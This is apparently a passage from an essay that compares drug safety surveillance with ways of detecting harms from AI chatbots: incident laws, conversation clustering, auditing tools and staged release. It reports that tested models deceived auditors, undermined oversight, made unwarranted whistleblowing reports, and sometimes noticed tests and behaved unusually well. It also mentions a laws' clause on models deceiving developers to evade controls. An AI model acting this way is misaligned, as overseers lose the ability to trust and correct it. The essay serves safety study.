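In PEM, the Southampton unit knew only that a patient had collected the tablets. A chatbot company can see which account used which version of a model, and when. The records are weaker when another business builds a product on the model, because the developer may not know who uses that product. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone can run the model on their own computer, and the developer has no record of who does.

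The same records supply a denominator. For a study of Claude Code, a programming tool, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, so it could work out how often something happened per session or per person. Nobody could calculate such rates from yellow cards, and outsiders usually can't calculate them for AI because each company decides which totals to publish.

Developers can arrange a comparison group more easily than the Southampton unit could. Doctors chose who received a new drug, so cetirizine seemed to cause conjunctivitis that was probably due to hay fever. A chatbot company can give a new version to a random few per cent of its users and keep everyone else on the old one. The two groups should then be alike in everything except the model.

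The record of events is much poorer. A family doctor's notes cover falls, rashes and hospital admissions, but a chatbot's records include these only if the user mentions them, and a user who becomes seriously ill may stop writing. OpenAI's counts of possible psychosis and suicidal planning target problems the company had already named. To copy PEM's green form, a developer could have a model check a sample of conversations for any mention of a new illness, an injury, a large loss of money, an arrest or a break with family. The model would not assess whether the chatbot had contributed.

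The studies that Anthropic has opened to outside researchers also don't follow people over time. Each study draws its own random sample of conversations, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), so it cannot show how one person's conversations changed over several months.

### What the law requires companies to report

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in three American states, California, New York and Illinois, that deal with incident reporting by developers of the most powerful models. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a "critical safety incident" in four parts. In the copy of the law at AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), they are, in substance:

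- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

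A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

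A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts the act's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days. Under the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. That is close to the yellow card's standard of suspicion. The bill repeats California's four-part definition of an incident almost word for word, so New York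 will receive reports sooner but only about the same short list of events.

Practolol's harm would not have met this definition or OpenAI's criteria. Unless a court decided that a chatbot encouraging a sick user counted as a loss of control, most reported cases of delusions involving chatbots would not meet the definition either, because the users fell ill one at a time.

Members of the public can submit reports in both states, which British patients could not do in 1970. They have to explain why the event qualifies, and the state offices don't have to review these reports, only those from developers. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Neither law requires reports to include how many people were using the model, so, as with the yellow cards, the reports alone won't be enough to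 calculate how common an event is among users. Both states keep individual reports out of public records and will publish anonymised summaries once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

California's list was broader before amendments limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. That wording leaves out many near misses. Pho (September 2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law had not covered a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. A hack that injures nobody and costs less than a billion dollars can qualify only under the fourth part of the definition, which requires the model to have deceived its own developer.

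In August, OpenAI said California's rules should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

A closed list is defensible in a law like this, because a company that faces penalties for failing to report needs to know what it must report, and a requirement to report "anything odd" is hard to enforce. Dunlop could ask doctors for "any untoward condition" because their reports were voluntary. A state could add a similar voluntary channel for anything not on the list, with the same promise of confidentiality.

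The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has a wider scope. Developers who sign it agree to assess four named dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They also agree to follow a process for identifying other "systemic risks" by considering possible harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A company that followed such a process seriously in 2024 might well have listed delusions, since Østergaard had already published his warning. The process is less likely to help with a harm like practolol's, because experts asked in 1969 to list everything a heart drug might do are unlikely to have thought of scarred eyelids. The code also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, which does not depend on anyone thinking of the harm first.

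Public databases are the most open reporting channel. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of any kind of harm from anyone, but its editors work largely from news stories, and a story appears only after somebody suspects the AI system. Such a database could have collected the reports about chatbots and delusions in 2025, as journalists were already doing, but it would probably have contained nothing about the problem a year earlier.

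### Sorting conversations without preset topics

A developer's own conversation records do not depend on suspicion in this way, but there are too many for anyone to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to search these records for "unknown unknowns".

Clio uses a model to read each conversation and write a short answer to a question, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary for it. The system arranges the groups into broader categories, and an analyst explores them on a kind of map. Nobody chooses the groups in advance, but they depend on the question someone chose, so a question about what users want will not show how they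 are feeling.

One of the groups consisted of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but the accounts turned out to be an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic removed it. The company also ran Clio after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, because it did not think it could foresee every way this might go wrong.

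These searches found cases that nobody had pointed out, but the abuses in the paper are all familiar kinds, such as spam, sexual role-play, resold accounts and political campaigning. The paper therefore has no example of Clio finding a type of harm that was new to Anthropic.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 ordinary topics, in 15 languages | 94% in the right category (5% by guessing) |
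| 19,488 artificial conversations on 18 worrying topics | 84% in the right category |
| People checked summaries of 200 real conversations | 96% accurate |
| People checked 5,904 assignments to groups | About 3% did not clearly belong |

The lower score on worrying topics may be partly due to the test itself, because Claude was reluctant to write realistic conversations about making drugs or glorifying violence. Errors in the summaries were most common in long conversations with several topics, where the model left some topics out. These omissions could matter a good deal for detecting harms that develop over a long exchange.

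A bigger reservation is that each ordinary topic made up a twentieth of the test data, and a new harm would start out far rarer than that. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviour and cannot observe what people do after a conversation. It is at least cheap, as they estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the company has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to three outside groups. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote their own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations in April and May 2026. METR's sample included conversations from before and after the release of a new model, which gave it a simple comparison group.

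The Oxford study comes closest to event recording, because it measured how users seemed to feel as well as what Claude did. For example, users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. But the study measured both in the same conversation, so it is unclear whether Claude's warmth improved users' mood or the reverse.

### False alarms

According to the appendix to that report, Insights may often raise false alarms. The instructions for naming groups favour titles that clearly describe harm, which helps researchers find real problems but also makes ordinary conversations look sinister. Claude may also do this by habit, describing sensible help with a legal question as "uncredentialed legal advice", or agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation without allowing the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every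 one.

The accuracy figures from 2024 covered only the topics of conversations, so they do not show how serious this is. Anthropic did not validate Claude's judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's emotions, the judgements that matter most for finding a harm like sycophancy. Two runs on the same conversations will also produce different groups, so Anthropic advises researchers to estimate how common a harm is by counting with fixed categories instead of using the groups.

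Given that advice, it seems sensible to start with an open-ended search, which can find a strange group of conversations much as a case report draws attention to a strange illness. A targeted count can then show whether such conversations are more common with one model than another. Venning's anecdotal reports needed the same kind of checking.

Checking is harder here than in Southampton, where the staff could ask the doctor for details. Outside researchers using Insights never see the conversations, so a badly worded question can produce misleading groups without anyone noticing. Researchers can first try their questions on a public collection of conversations, but people in that collection use chatbots more casually, and some questions that worked well there failed on conversations with Claude.

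Loosening the privacy rules would help, but it would also put users' privacy at greater risk. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from artificial conversations even with the existing protections, by planting their own messages in a local copy of the system.

### Searching before release

All these methods need users, and some harms would ideally be found before a model has any. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that automates part of the search. A researcher describes in ordinary language what to investigate. An AI auditor then invents a setting, plays the user and talks to the model over several turns. Another model scores the conversations, and the researcher reads the most worrying ones.

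In a pilot, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 such instructions. The models sometimes deceived the auditor, undermined oversight or cooperated with misuse. Some also tried to report supposed wrongdoing by the organisation they were working for, even when the scenario described something clearly harmless, such as a company dumping clean water into the sea.

Petri is only partly an open-ended search. The instructions covered behaviours already named, including deception and sycophancy, and the scores measured a fixed set of qualities. But within a conversation, the auditor can adapt to the replies. A researcher who reads the whole exchange may notice something that no score measures, as a pathologist might notice an odd-looking organ.

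The results also need careful reading. Open Source For You's *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits* notes that the scoring models may be biased and that an auditor may reveal that the conversation is a test. A model that notices may behave unusually well or play along with a story it does not believe. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the tests more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios.

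Suppose the scoring model wrongly flags 2% of conversations. Testing each of the 14 models once on each of the 111 instructions would produce about 31 false alarms, which a person could read in a day or two. A million conversations would produce 20,000. But a small sample can miss rare behaviour. By the rule of three, a model that behaves well in all 111 conversations could still plausibly misbehave in as many as one of every 37 like them.

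Human testers have an advantage in that they don't need a list of qualities to score. But developers often choose them for their knowledge of particular dangers. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts from fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and they naturally looked for problems in their own fields.

General testers can do better. Some thought the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no good way to weigh their unease against its figures. Event recording offers one. Each tester could talk to either the old or the new version, without knowing which, and write down anything odd. Suppose 50 people tested each version, and ten recorded that the new one felt off, compared with two for the old one. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. The company would then have a reason to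 delay the new version, even if nobody could say what was wrong with it.

### An invented example: one user in 10,000

Suppose a new version of a chatbot leads one user in every 10,000 to stop taking a prescribed medicine each week. Suppose also that some users of the old version stop for their own reasons, and that everyone who stops mentions it in a conversation. The company randomly assigns users to the two versions and compares them after a week. This table shows how many users each version needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference.

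| Users who stop anyway each week | Users who stop with the new version | Users needed on each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | About 235,000 |
| 10 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 | About 1.65 million |
| 100 in 10,000 | 101 in 10,000 | About 15.7 million |

If nobody stopped for other reasons, there would be a 95% chance of at least one case among 30,000 users on the new version. The ordinary cases cause most of the difficulty, as they did with practolol's rashes.

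A PEM study of 10,000 patients is far too small to reach these numbers, but a large AI company could reach them. The two groups in the middle row total 3.3 million people, about 0.4% of the 800 million who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025. If each person had ten conversations a week, reading them all at Clio's estimated price would cost about $16,000. A company whose chatbot had two million users would have too few to do the study in a week.

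A sample of the size the outside researchers received would be far too small. Among 250,000 users, with one conversation from each, about 25 would mention stopping because of the new version. Insights drops or merges small groups to protect privacy. If the minimum were 50 conversations, an example Annamalai and colleagues use, those 25 would never appear as a separate group, even if they were distinctive. Anthropic does not apply these minimums when its own staff use the system for safety work.

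The model that reads the conversations will also make mistakes. In the middle row, if it catches 80% of the real cases but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, more than half of its flags would be false, and each version would need about 4.5 million users.

Monitoring more users would not help if the rate of false flags differed between the versions. The new version might write in a more emotional style that raised false flags from 10 to 11 in every 10,000 users. That increase alone would look like a harm affecting one user in 10,000.

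All of this assumes that somebody has thought to count people who stop taking their medicine. In an open-ended search, the company might compare 2,000 groups of conversations, and about 100 of them would differ "significantly" by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm to 5%, it would need about 5.4 million users on each version, even if every conversation were read without error. It could also treat each difference as a lead to check in a fresh sample, as Skegg and Doll suggested for trials. Conversations are plentiful, so checking takes days, whereas PEM would have needed another year of prescriptions.

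### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Practolol remained the same molecule from 1970 to 1975, whereas AI companies replace or alter their models every few months, sometimes every few weeks. If a harm takes ten weeks to develop, the user may have talked to three versions by then, and the company may have retired the one that caused it. A comparison between versions would miss the harm if all three caused it.

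A company could keep a random group of users on one version for six months. This would cost money, and users might object to missing improvements. The results could also arrive too late to affect that version, but they would still be useful if the harm came from something later versions shared, such as a tendency to agree with people.

Another difference is that AI can harm people who have never used it. The spam that Clio uncovered was a nuisance to people searching the web, and a cyberattack hurts the owners of the computers it hits and their customers. None of them appears in the developer's records as a user. Thalidomide also injured people who had not taken the drug, but the Southampton unit could find children exposed to a new drug through their mothers' prescriptions. No similar record links a chatbot account to the victim of a fraud. Banks, police forces and hospitals may notice a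 rise in such harms, but they will often not know whether AI was involved.

Privacy is easier to deal with. Patients' notes were also confidential, but they were brief, and the unit dealt with the doctor rather than the patient. A chatbot's records can contain everything a person has confided over months. A company or an independent body could recruit volunteers, including people who do not use the chatbot, and ask them each month what had happened in their lives, instead of searching the records more deeply. This would resemble Dollery's plan for patients to report their own symptoms by post.

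Such a panel would record events away from the screen and follow the same people for as long as they agreed to it. But volunteers tend to differ from other users, and someone in the middle of a delusion might well stop answering. The panel would also cover far fewer people than the company's records. With 100,000 volunteers, it could detect a common harm, but not the one in the invented example.

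The most serious objection to event monitoring is that it can detect a harm only after people have suffered it. In the middle row of the example, about 165 people would have stopped their medicine because of the new version before the company could expect to see the excess. This may be tolerable when most of them can start again. But if the harm involved a biological weapon, the first event could itself be a disaster, so developers have good reason to run targeted tests for such dangers before release.

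Staged release is the usual response to harms between these extremes. If the company in the example had given the new version to all 800 million users at once, the harm would have affected 80,000 people in the first week instead of 165. Anthropic was more cautious with its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to selected organisations. MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026) reports that it added about 150 more in June 2026, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first.

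The early users in a staged release like that are unlikely to resemble the later ones. Staff at a water company can find out whether a model is dangerous when skilled people use it, but their experience will reveal little about how it affects a lonely teenager who talks to it every night. A slow harm can also go unnoticed at every stage if each lasts only a few weeks. And staging works only while the developer can still withdraw the model. ICI could stop supplying practolol, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies.
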